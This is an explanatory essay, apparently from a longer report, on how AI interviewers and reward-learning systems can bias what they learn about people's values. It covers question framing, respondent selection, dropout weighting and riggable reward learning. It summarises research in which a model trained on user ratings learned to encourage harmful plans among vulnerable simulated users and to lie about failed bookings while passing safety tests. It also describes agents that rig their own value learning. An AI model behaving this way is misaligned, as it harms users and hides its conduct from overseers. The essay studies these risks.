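Ordinary chatbots also tend to confirm what people say, though rarely so misleadingly. In the conversations about feminism, GPT-4o praised participants' insights in at least 94% of cases in every group, without being told to. Frantzi and colleagues found no association between excessive agreeableness and opinion change. But Gemini classified 87% to 98% of the conversations in each group as excessively agreeable, so the researchers had few others to compare them with.

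Participants who talked to an excessively agreeable AI rated its arguments as closer to their own beliefs, by about 2.7 points on an 11-point scale, and found the conversation more persuasive by 1.7 points. Yet the three groups that talked to the AI rated it about equally persuasive, even though it had shifted their views by different amounts and in different directions. An AI interviewer therefore can't measure its influence on people by asking whether they found it persuasive.

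### Framing in ordinary replies

AI systems can slant an issue without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations between five language models and users who wanted information or advice about politics, mental health, marketing or everyday science. They then used another model to check 7,657 of the replies for persuasive techniques. It detected framing in 34.3% of them, compared with about 5% of popular human comments on Reddit about the same topics.

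Framing here means presenting something in a favourable or unfavourable light, whether or not it changes anyone's answer. The instructions to the labelling model include an example in which a reply to a smoker opens with sympathy and then gives the "good news" about quitting. Even if the facts are correct, an interviewer that introduced a value question this way would be telling the respondent which answer to feel good about.

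The audit found at least one persuasive technique in all but three of the replies, but the most common was giving logical reasons, which most people want when they ask for advice. The language model's labels are also unreliable, since only about 58% matched those of human experts. A language model played the users too, so the audit measures how often the techniques appear and provides no evidence of their effect on people.

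One technique in the audit, "reflective thinking", encourages people to work through their own reasons, largely by asking questions, such as what makes a smoker think about quitting now. It appeared in about 21% of ordinary replies but in only 3.7% when the researchers told the models to be persuasive, while framing rose to about 53%. The models evidently switch from asking questions to making statements when told to persuade, but these figures don't show whether questions would have worked better.

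### Asking for the reason behind an answer

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed about their hopes and fears for AI. Claude conducted 80,508 interviews with people in 159 countries, asking everyone a fixed set of questions and writing its own follow-ups. One of the fixed questions was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Others asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and how AI's development might go against the person's vision or values. Claude then classified the transcripts, putting each person's main wish into a single category.

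Many people began by talking about productivity but mentioned other priorities when Claude asked what they hoped to gain from it. For instance, a wish to automate email became a wish for more time with family. In the final results, 18.8% of people mainly wanted to do better work, 11.1% wanted free time and 9.7% wanted financial independence.

The follow-up may have changed these figures a lot. Anthropic describes the people in the last two groups as seeing productivity as a means to free time or money. If all of them had mentioned productivity first and Claude had classified only their first answers, it would have put about 40% of people, instead of 19%, in the group that mainly wanted to be better at work. The real difference was probably smaller, since some may have mentioned family or money straight away.

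On one reading, the follow-up produced deeper answers. Automating email is a means to something else, so a system that stopped at that answer would learn little about what the person values. The first question may also have led people to talk about work, because that is what many of them use AI for. Nearly a fifth still ended up in the category for better work, so the follow-up did not push everyone away from it.

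On the other reading, the follow-up shaped the answers. Asking what productivity would make possible implies that people want it for the sake of something else. Someone who enjoys being good at their job must either reject that premise or think of a further purpose, and time with family is an easy and respectable one to name. Because the classification allowed only one main wish, the second answer could replace the first. If Claude mostly asked this kind of follow-up when people began with work, the totals would shift away from work even if everyone's first answer reflected their real priorities.

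Anthropic could test this by leaving out the follow-up for a random half of participants and asking everyone a week later whether they would prefer better work or more free time. If the follow-up only uncovers existing priorities, both halves should choose free time equally often, but if it shapes priorities and the effect lasts a week, the half that got it should choose free time more often. Anthropic's main account of the study describes no such comparison, so both explanations remain possible.

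The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because Claude asked about hopes first and then about concerns in relation to those hopes. Anthropic acknowledges that this could make people focus on the positives and on tensions between their hopes and concerns. It argues, however, that an effect of the interview's structure should be roughly uniform, whereas the link between a hope and the matching fear was much stronger for some topics than for others. This is a reasonable defence of the differences between topics, but not of the overall level of optimism, since putting hopes first could make everyone more positive by a similar amount. Claude rated 67% of participants as positive about AI overall, but all participants were existing users. Because one model conducted every interview, nobody can estimate the effect of the interview's design from these data.

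### AI and human interviewers compared

Comparing AI interviewers with human ones would show whether an AI gets different answers. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to an AI or a human interviewer, in what they describe as the first direct comparison of data quality. Both kinds of interviewer used the same text chat and main questions, and were told to avoid leading questions. The AI mainly wrote follow-up questions. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts.

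The AI and human interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from each student. Answers to individual questions tended to be longer with a human, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only students who talked to the AI skipped questions. Nearly all answers were on topic in both groups. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could have missed a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

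The AI's results are encouraging, particularly because it was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers. But on the first day it repeated questions and once wrote long passages unrelated to the interview, so the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day and revised the system.

The comparison is less informative about bias. Guven and colleagues measured how much students wrote and how relevant and specific it was, but an answer can score well on all three even if the interviewer suggested it. The AI also asked more follow-ups, which gave it more opportunities to influence the students. The interviews were about asking for help with university work, and students mostly described things that had happened to them. Answers about values may be easier to influence, because people often form a view while they answer.

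### What it would take to isolate the question

None of these experiments isolated the effect of which value question an AI asked or how it worded the question. The closest evidence on values comes from the earlier experiment about stealing bread, which found no clear sign that GPT-4's questions had changed people's views. But its groups were small, and it did not compare different wordings.

In a direct test, an AI interviewer would ask each person a series of questions without commenting on the answers. The researchers would randomly assign the wording of those questions, or the rule for choosing them, and then ask everyone the same final question in the same words. They would also need several wordings of each kind, so that the result did not depend on one unusual phrase.

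The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference d between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / d²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes in their answers. In the conversations about feminism with no assigned position, σ was about 1.5. Detecting an effect as large as the 0.37 points in that group would take about 250 people per group. If the questions alone caused half of it, the experiment would need about 1,000 per group, or 2,000 interviews in total. Claude conducted about 40 times as many for Anthropic in a week.

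## How choosing whom to ask changes the result

A child who wants to stay out late may ask the more lenient parent. An AI system can collect equally one-sided answers even if it gains nothing from them. This can happen when it picks respondents to save effort and the people who are easiest to learn from tend to hold the same view.

### Consistency and cost

Researchers who work on reward learning call the respondent a teacher, and they call the choice of respondent active teacher selection. Each teacher has a rationality parameter β, which describes how consistently the teacher picks the option with the higher utility u:

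P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b)))).

A teacher with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better option. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate β added for each teacher.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses which teacher to ask when it already knows each teacher's β. The system draws a pair of options at random and calculates how accurate its estimate of the utilities would be, on average, after each teacher's answer. It then asks the teacher whose answer should make the estimate most accurate, and updates the estimate. In a simulation of restaurant choices with 21 teachers, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, it learned the utilities more accurately than a system that always asked the most consistent teacher.

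A less consistent teacher can be more informative because mistakes carry information about how close two options are. Suppose the system knows that patient A has the higher utility but doesn't know whether the gap is 0.5 or 2. A very consistent teacher (β = 10) picks A at least 99% of the time in both cases, so the system learns almost nothing about the gap from the answer. A less consistent teacher (β = 1) picks A 62% of the time if the gap is small and 88% if it is large. If both gaps are equally likely, this teacher's answer provides 0.067 bits, about twenty times as much as the more consistent teacher's. In the simulations, it was best to ask a very consistent teacher early on, to find out which option is better, and a less consistent one later, to find out by how much.

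*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) added a cost for asking each teacher. Suppose two hypotheses about the right kidney policy are equally likely and predict opposite answers. A surgeon answers correctly 95% of the time and costs $30 per question, while a member of the public answers correctly 80% of the time and costs $1. The surgeon's answer provides 0.71 bits of information and the other person's provides 0.28, so a system that maximizes information per dollar should ask the public. In the paper's method, the system instead plans several steps ahead. At each step, it can either act on what it has learned or pay to ask a particular teacher, and it judges whether a better estimate would repay the cost.

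In one set of simulations, the system recommended conference papers to a student and could consult three professors, one of whom answered at random. It earned more reward and learned the utilities far more accurately when it could choose which professor to ask than when the professor was picked at random.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that a selection strategy must also decide whether the teacher should be a human or a language model. A language model is cheap and can be very consistent, so a rule that considers only β and cost would often choose it, whether or not its answers match what anyone values.

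### When disagreement looks like unreliability

Both systems treat all teachers as having the same utilities and differing only in how consistently they report them. That may be reasonable for COVID-19 tests, the "teachers" in another of Freedman and colleagues' simulations, but it is a poor assumption for surgeons and patients, who may want different things.

The assumption does most damage when the system has to estimate β. If everyone agrees that b is better than a, and a teacher picks b with probability p, rearranging the formula above gives

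β × (u(b) − u(a)) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Freedman and colleagues tested an estimate of this kind in simulation, and it was accurate for two teachers who did share the same utilities. But the formula can only be used if the better option is already known. In a study of people's values, that is what the system is meant to find out, and the obvious substitute is its own current prediction.

Suppose a respondent gives the answer that fits their own values 90% of the time, but on some pairs those values favour the option the system ranks lower. The table shows what the system would conclude, taking every utility gap to be 1.

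| Pairs on which the respondent's values differ from the system's prediction | Answers that match the prediction | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Everyone in the table is equally consistent, but the system infers that the person in the last row answers at random. Random answers contain no information, so the system has no reason to ask that person another question. It may still ask the people in the middle rows, because a lower β is sometimes more informative, but it will treat their disagreements as mistakes.

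A system that judges respondents' reliability by how well they match its predictions can reinforce its own errors. The predictions come from the people it has already asked, so respondents who agree with them look reliable, get more of the questions and move the predictions further towards their own views. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β, the parameter for how reliably a person answers, could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system with biased estimates may ask some groups too rarely.

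A similar assumption appears in methods that weigh answers after collecting them. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) infer a "latent true preference" for each pair of responses while scoring each rater by how often they match it. Comparisons on which reliable raters disagree then count for less in training, down to about half the weight of a unanimous one. The method also learns each rater's typical errors. If a dissenter chooses against the inferred preference nine times out of ten, whether it favors response A or B, the formula counts that person's vote for A as strong evidence for B. The calculation treats the inferred preference as the one correct answer, although Huang and colleagues say they don't mean it that way.

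*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how often such scores catch dissenters instead of careless people, using data from real raters. The test required datasets that kept the answers of known spammers, and only two of 22 candidates qualified. In the first, 123 people had judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe, and in the second, 207 online workers had answered questions about their working conditions. Earlier checks had marked 15% of the first group and 19% of the second as spammers. The researchers ranked everyone by three common reliability scores and removed the lowest-ranked first.

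The scores worked best when the researchers removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of participants. When they removed more than about 5%, every method moved the average answer further from that of the genuine participants, often because it removed people who disagreed. On the survey of workers, no score classified people more accurately than treating everyone as genuine.

The scores also missed many real spammers. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who clicks "no" every time will often agree with other people if "no" is the usual answer, so a system that selects for agreement might rate this person highly. The evidence comes from only two datasets, and the spam labels were judgments, though they were based on more than the answers.

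*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says that every developer has to decide whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected answers, and it finds that technical reports justify such decisions only partly or not at all. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, high agreement between raters can result from removing the people who disagreed.

Predicting the missing answers, as the system by Ding and colleagues does, can misrepresent people who often disagree with others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods for predicting individual people's ratings of texts on 46 datasets. The predictions were worse for people who disagreed more with others. They were not significantly worse for people who had given few ratings, so it is doubtful that asking dissenters a few extra questions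 would correct the predictions about them. When someone's answer differs from the prediction, the answer may be noise, in which case the system should ask that person less, or the system may have misunderstood them, in which case it should ask more. A system that estimates β while assuming shared values can only treat the answer as noise.

### A 60/40 split from equal numbers

Selection can distort a result even if the system invites everyone and treats them alike. Suppose the system asks 1,000 people who should get a kidney first. Half favor the patients who would gain the most years of life, and half favor those who have waited longest. The first group gives short, definite replies, 90% of which are usable. The second group often says that it depends on the patient, which the system can't turn into a choice, so only 60% of their replies are usable. The data then contain 450 answers for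 years of life and 300 for waiting time, a split of 60% to 40%.

Inverse-probability weighting can correct this. Each answer counts 1/π times, where π is the probability that a person like this one gives a usable answer:

share for years = (sum of 1/π over answers for years) / (sum of 1/π over all answers).

Here the weighted answers for years add up to 450 / 0.9 = 500 and those for waiting time to 300 / 0.6 = 500, which restores the even split. Unequal weights make an average less precise, but the loss is small in this case, since the 750 weighted answers are about as informative as 720 unweighted ones.

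But this calculation used the response rate for each view, and nobody can observe the views of people who gave no usable answer. In practice, an analyst has to use something known about everyone, such as age. Suppose half the 1,000 people are young, and that 80% of the young but only 20% of the old put years of life first. The usable answers come from 84% of the young and 66% of the old. Weighting by these rates gives

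(360 / 0.84 + 90 / 0.66) / 1,000 ≈ 56.5%

for years of life, which removes only about a third of the bias. Within each age group, the people who favour years are still more likely to give a usable answer, and the weights can't see that. If usable answers had depended on age alone, the correction would have been complete.

The method fails for people who have no chance of being in the data. Suppose 200 of the 500 people who put waiting time first never use the service that runs the interviews. The remaining 300 give 180 usable answers, which the weights scale back up to 300, and the result is 62.5% for years of life. Weighting cannot account for the missing 200, because 1/π is undefined when π is zero.

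Active selection can create such zeros by itself. If a system always asks the most informative respondent, everyone else has zero probability of being asked at that step. If it instead draws respondents at random, with unequal but recorded probabilities, the analyst knows that part of π exactly. Very low probabilities are also a problem, because if the system approaches some group only 1% of the time, each answer from that group counts a hundred times, and a few careless replies can change the total substantially.

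### Respondents whom the system treats differently

A system can also ask everyone but treat people differently according to how they are likely to respond. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this in training on users' ratings, where a thumbs-up in effect answers the question "Was this a good reply?"

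The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, another model rated its replies from the user's point of view, and training reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth. The conversations covered therapy, booking tickets, advice about a risky action, and politics. At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour in some way. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and theft in the therapy conversations, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

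In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, most users gave higher ratings to sound advice, and only a minority rewarded the model for encouraging what they already wanted to do. The model could read background notes with hints that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

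Further tests, in which half the users were exploitable, varied the clue:

- **Favourite colour:** the notes mentioned red things for exploitable users and blue things for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described character.
- **Opening message only:** without any notes, and with messages that made the two types hard to tell apart, the model struggled after one message but had no trouble after two.
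- **Identical openings:** the model could sort users only by how they reacted during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the rest.

The last result is the most relevant to interviews because the model's first turn served as a test of whom it was talking to. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can't target that person's weaknesses. An AI interviewer doesn't have this limit, because its questions are meant to gather information about the respondent.

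Average scores hardly reveal such behaviour. With 2% of users exploitable, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A random check of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no exploitable user. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It also improved the test scores, which could give a false sense of security. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking task, the trained model then stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking.

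All the users in these experiments were simulated, because of the cost and ethical problems of a trial with real users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote their backgrounds and opening messages, and Llama-3-8B or GPT-4o-mini produced their replies and ratings. The researchers decided which users would reward harm, so the study gives no estimate of how many real people would, and they acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic. The same pattern appeared in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, which found that training on human feedback could lead models to mislead real evaluators about whether an answer or a program was correct. That finding makes the general mechanism more credible, but the evidence that models target a small minority comes from the simulations.

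### Seeking out people who disagree

Selection can also favour minorities. In annotator-centric active learning, the system chooses a text and then a rater for it, aiming to cover the range of opinion. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing the rater. The most informative test used 990 conversations with a chatbot. A pool of 172 people had judged whether the chatbot's replies were safe, with about 73 judgments per conversation.

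The table shows how many fewer judgments each method used than the full set. It also shows how far the trained model's predictions were from people's judgments, both overall and for the tenth of raters whose judgments it predicted least accurately.

| Whom the system asks about a conversation | Judgments saved | Overall error | Error for the worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone available | 0.1% | 0.110 | 0.427 |
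| A random rater | 36.8% | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| The rater who has most often given the rarest answer | 32.7% | 0.101 | 0.450 |
| The rater who has seen the least similar conversations | 38.2% | 0.098 | 0.447 |
| The rater whose record least resembles the others' | 30.0% | 0.142 | 0.370 |

Van der Meer and colleagues report that their approach needed up to about 40% fewer judgments. Nearly all of that reduction came from collecting judgments one at a time, since choosing raters at random already cut the number by 36.8%. Choosing the most distinctive raters served the worst-off raters much better but clearly lowered overall accuracy.

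Seeking out distinctive raters also made opinion look more divided than it was. Near the end of the process, this method had matched the true level of disagreement in only 17% of conversations, compared with 64% when raters were chosen at random. Developers may accept this distortion if they want to know which objections exist, but they should not use the raw totals to estimate how common those objections are.

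The approach needs a large and varied pool of raters. On two other collections, with about three or four judgments per text, it had little or no advantage over ordinary active learning because there were so few raters to choose from. The researchers also caution that a method that seeks out rare answers can be too sensitive to very small groups or to plain errors, since a careless rater can look as distinctive as a thoughtful dissenter.

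*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) uses a model with a separate output for each rater, so that it can predict both individual and group judgments. On two collections of hate speech judgments, with 6 and 18 raters, the model did nearly as well with about 30% of the judgments as with all of them. The recommended version uses the predictions to pick the texts on which the group seems most uncertain, then asks every available rater about them. A version that picked individual raters did well on only one collection. The method needs the same raters to stay available long enough for the model to learn about each one.

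Both studies replayed judgments that people had already given, so everyone the system "asked" was certain to answer.

### People who decline and people who leave

In a real interview, respondents partly select themselves. The people in Anthropic's 80,508 interviews were Claude users who had chosen to take part, so people who avoid AI were left out. A self-selected sample can be huge and still be weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. Suppose 10% of the people invited take part, and 60% of them favour a policy. Support among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if all the others oppose it, to 96%, if they all favour it. Actual support is unlikely to be at either extreme, but sending ten times as many invitations at the same response rate would not narrow the range.

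Other people start an interview but leave before the end. Suppose people who prioritize years of life have a 1% chance of leaving after each question, and people who prioritize waiting time have a 3% chance. Then 82% of the first group and 54% of the second will finish 20 questions. If the groups start out equal in size, the completed interviews will again be split 60/40.

Adaptive questioning can cause the same problem even when everyone is equally patient, because people whose values are harder to infer are asked more questions and so have more chances to leave. Suppose everyone has a 3% chance of leaving after each question, and the system continues until it is confident about the person's values. Someone with common views might need 5 questions, and someone with unusual views might need 20. About 86% of people with common views will finish, compared with 54% of people with unusual views.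 If the two groups start out the same size, people with common views will make up 61% of the completed interviews.

People who leave an interview partway provide some answers, unlike those who decline to take part. If everyone gets the same opening question, an analyst can compare the first answers of people who left with those of people who finished, and weight the completed interviews to account for the difference. This works only to the extent that the first answer captures whatever made people leave. If an AI interviewer tailors even its first question to each respondent, the analyst has no common first question on which to compare the two groups.

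## When the system gains from one answer

A system that gains from a particular answer has an incentive to look for a question or respondent that will produce it. This can happen when one system both learns what people want and is rewarded for providing it. Developers usually separate these two stages, as in RLHF, but *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that does both at once. Each answer then affects how the system's later actions are scored, so some answers lead to more reward than others. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had already traced this incentive to a conflict between an agent's current values and those it might learn. An agent that acts on its current values has an incentive to steer its learning towards values that suit them.

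### Two parents and one career

In the main example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent for advice and treats the answer as final. Armstrong and colleagues assume banking is the easier career to succeed in, so a child who adopts the banker's reward function earns 10 points and one who adopts the doctor's earns 1.

The definitions concern how much the choice of parent can affect the outcome. Let h be a history, meaning the full record of what the system did and observed, and let π be a policy, meaning a rule for what to do, such as "ask the mother". The learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h). Averaged over everything that might happen, the probability of ending up with R is

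P(R | π) = sum over h of P(h | π) × P(R | h).

With two candidate reward functions, learning is riggable if the choice of policy from some point in the process onwards can change this probability, and unriggable otherwise.

Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition. Let μ be a complete description of the world, including how each parent would answer. Learning is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

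The world alone determines which reward function is right, and the answers only provide evidence about which world this is. All uninfluenceable learning is therefore unriggable, but the reverse isn't true. The same child, with the same rule for learning, can fall into any of the three categories depending on what the parents might say:

| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning is |
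|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

The middle row fails the stricter test because of worlds where the parents disagree. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child becomes certain that banking or medicine is right, depending on which parent the child asks. No single fact about that world can make both conclusions correct.

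In the last row, the child isn't learning anything, since choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career. A child who wants the most points will ask the mother, even if asking her loses a point whichever career follows. The child then earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 for asking the father. Yet asking the mother is the worse action under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. An unriggable process never goes wrong in this way, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can, under some reassignment of the reward functions to its possible conclusions.

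Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong, because a system that can't change the average conclusion can still gain from how it reaches that conclusion. In one example, a coin decides whether a system plays white or black in a game of chess, and the system normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the coin lands, it can choose to reverse the rule and earn the point if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the point will be for a white win, so the learning is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the system does best by reversing the rule and then losing.

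### Three bad policies on a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues then trained simple agents on a version of the career example. The agent starts on a grid of twelve squares, with money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money earns 10 points under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor's, and each turn subtracts 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gives each reward function a weight of one half.

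The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, which aims for whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own count | True score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
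| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, either one equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent can already predict the mother's answer, but its reward function doesn't change until it asks her. It spends four extra turns asking a question from which it learns nothing. An organisation behaves similarly when it consults the public only to get the answer it wants on record.

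The agent in the second row avoids a question whose answer it can predict. If it asked, it would have to go for the stethoscope, which is worth at most 1 point. As long as it doesn't ask, it counts the money as half of 10 points and, after the penalty for one turn, scores itself 4.9. Its true score is −0.1, because the mother would have said doctor and the money is worth nothing to a doctor. This failure would be hard to spot in a record of interviews because the agent never asks the question.

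When either parent might give any answer, the agent asks the father because he is closer. By its own count it averages 5.2, slightly more than the agent that makes the longer trip to the mother. But the father disagrees with the mother half the time, and in those cases the agent goes to the wrong square and scores −0.3. Its true average is (5.2 − 0.3) / 2 = 2.45. Choosing the father only shortens the agent's walk, so even a small saving in effort can lead a system to ask the wrong person.

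The researchers designed the grid to produce these results, so the results are not evidence of how often real systems behave this way. They do show that ordinary reward-seeking is enough to produce pointless questions, missing questions and badly chosen respondents, even in agents with no language and no concept of deceiving anyone.

### What people would have said

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If a system is told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change the goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the system can write its own goal. The goal is safe again if it is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the system on. The system can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note isn't evidence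 of what would otherwise have been there.

The same idea can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the correct reward function in each possible world is whatever the original process would have concluded under that policy. On the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother. For kidney allocation, the default could be a fixed questionnaire that researchers give to a random sample of the public. A hospital's program could still ask its own questions, but only to predict the results of that questionnaire, so it would gain nothing from a leading question.

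The outcome then depends on the default. The mother's answer was correct only because the researchers defined it that way, and if the father gives better advice, the counterfactual agent will reliably ignore him. Likewise, if the default questionnaire is badly worded, its bias will remain even though the system can't manipulate it. And if nobody ever gives out the questionnaire, there are no results to check the system's predictions against.

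Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer of an unriggable one has to decide a great deal in advance. This is a serious drawback for value questions, because researchers often learn only from the answers that they left something out, such as whether a patient once donated a kidney. The designer must also define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, which is an unsolved problem. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and correct.

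Armstrong's earlier paper proposed an "indifferent" agent, which has no stake in which values it ends up with. In the career example, a bonus of nine points for becoming a doctor would make the child indifferent. The child would no longer have a reason to avoid the father, but wouldn't have a reason to ask the better-informed parent either.

### The Bayesian defence

The child goes wrong by treating a parent's answer as what makes a career right. A Bayesian learner treats answers as evidence about something that was already true, and this rules out much of the trouble. If θ is a hypothesis about a person's values and y is the answer to a question, then

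sum over y of P(y) × P(θ | y) = P(θ).

If the learner weights each belief it might hold after the answer by how likely it thinks that answer is, the average equals its belief before asking. A question can make the learner more certain, but the learner can't expect it to shift the belief in a chosen direction. If it could predict that a question would raise its confidence in θ, it should have raised that confidence before asking.

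*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an assistance game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. θ is set at random before the game starts and never changes, and only the human sees it. The robot acts on its beliefs about θ and revises them as it watches the human.

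A robot in this position gains nothing from a false belief, because its reward depends on the real θ. It can also gain by asking. In the last row of the grid experiment, an agent that went straight for the money would average 4.9 points, while one that asked first would average 5.2. If the agent already knows what both parents will say, it has no reason to visit either.

The person has a reason to teach the system, which makes their answers harder to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Consider someone who values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, this person should make two staples. But if the robot starts by treating every preference as equally likely, it will infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the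 person makes one of each, the robot will infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the first choice but gains 4.1 on the second, so the more helpful answer doesn't match their immediate preference.

The right response model therefore depends on what people think the system will do with their answers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this point formally. How the robot updates its beliefs depends on the human's entire strategy as well as on the action it sees.

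### When the response model is wrong

Suppose a leading question gets a yes from 90% of people who mean yes and from 60% of people who mean no. The learner starts with a 50% probability that a person means yes, so it will get a yes (90 + 60) / 2 = 75% of the time. The table compares a learner that uses these rates with one that assumes a 10% error rate in both directions.

| Learner | Belief in yes after hearing yes | Belief in yes after hearing no | Average belief |
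|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the real rates | 60% | 20% | 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% |
| Assumes 10% errors both ways | 90% | 10% | 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% |

The learner with the correct model gives each yes less weight because the model accounts for how easy a yes is to get. The other learner takes each yes at face value, and its estimate rises from 50% to 70% on average, although the group is evenly split.

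More questions make the drift worse. If someone who means "no" answers 25 different leading questions, independently and at these rates, they will typically say "yes" 15 times and "no" 10 times. The mistaken learner multiplies its odds by 9 for each "yes" and divides them by 9 for each "no", and ends up with odds of about 59,000 to 1 that the person means "yes". The correct factors are 1.5 for a "yes" and 0.25 for a "no", which give odds of about 2,400 to 1 that the person means "no".

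The mistaken learner can't plan this drift. Its own model predicts that half the answers to the leading question will be yes, so it expects to stay at 50%. To exploit the error deliberately, a system would need one part that predicts answers better than the part that interprets them.

A system can learn to exploit the mistaken model by trial and error, without planning to. Suppose its score is 10 times its final belief in yes plus 1 times its final belief in no. With the mistaken model, a neutral question with a true error rate of 10% in each direction yields 5.5 points on average, while the leading question yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. Training that rewards high scores will reinforce the leading question, even though nothing in the system represents it as leading. With the correct model, both questions yield 5.5 points on average, so training does not favour either.

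A correct response model is still not enough if the system's interests differ from the respondent's. Suppose a hospital adopts the rule its program favours whenever the evidence makes it at least 60% likely that the person means yes. The hospital knows the error rates and interprets every answer correctly. With the neutral question, it hears yes half the time and adopts the rule half the time. With the leading question, it hears yes 75% of the time, and each yes makes it exactly 60% likely that the person means yes. The program can therefore raise its chance of getting the rule from 50% to 75% without changing the hospital's average belief. But the hospital's decisions then match what the person means only 65% of the time, compared with 90% for the neutral question. Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. In an assistance game, the program would choose the neutral question,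 because bad decisions would be as bad for it as for the person.

The defence also requires that the person's values don't change while the system asks about them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement only slightly. It lets the person's preferences change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be set before the game begins. Under that condition, it gives efficient learning methods whose average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved.

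They also prove that such guarantees fail if the preferences can depend on earlier rounds. In their example, the person sends a signal and the assistant has to name the person's current preference. With ten possible preferences and nine signals, some fixed code, chosen in hindsight, would have succeeded at least 90% of the time. But an adversary who picks each preference after studying the earlier rounds can hold the person and assistant to 50%, however long they play. This is a worst case, since an adversary doesn't choose people's values. But guarantees that assume settled preferences don't cover people who form a view while they answer.

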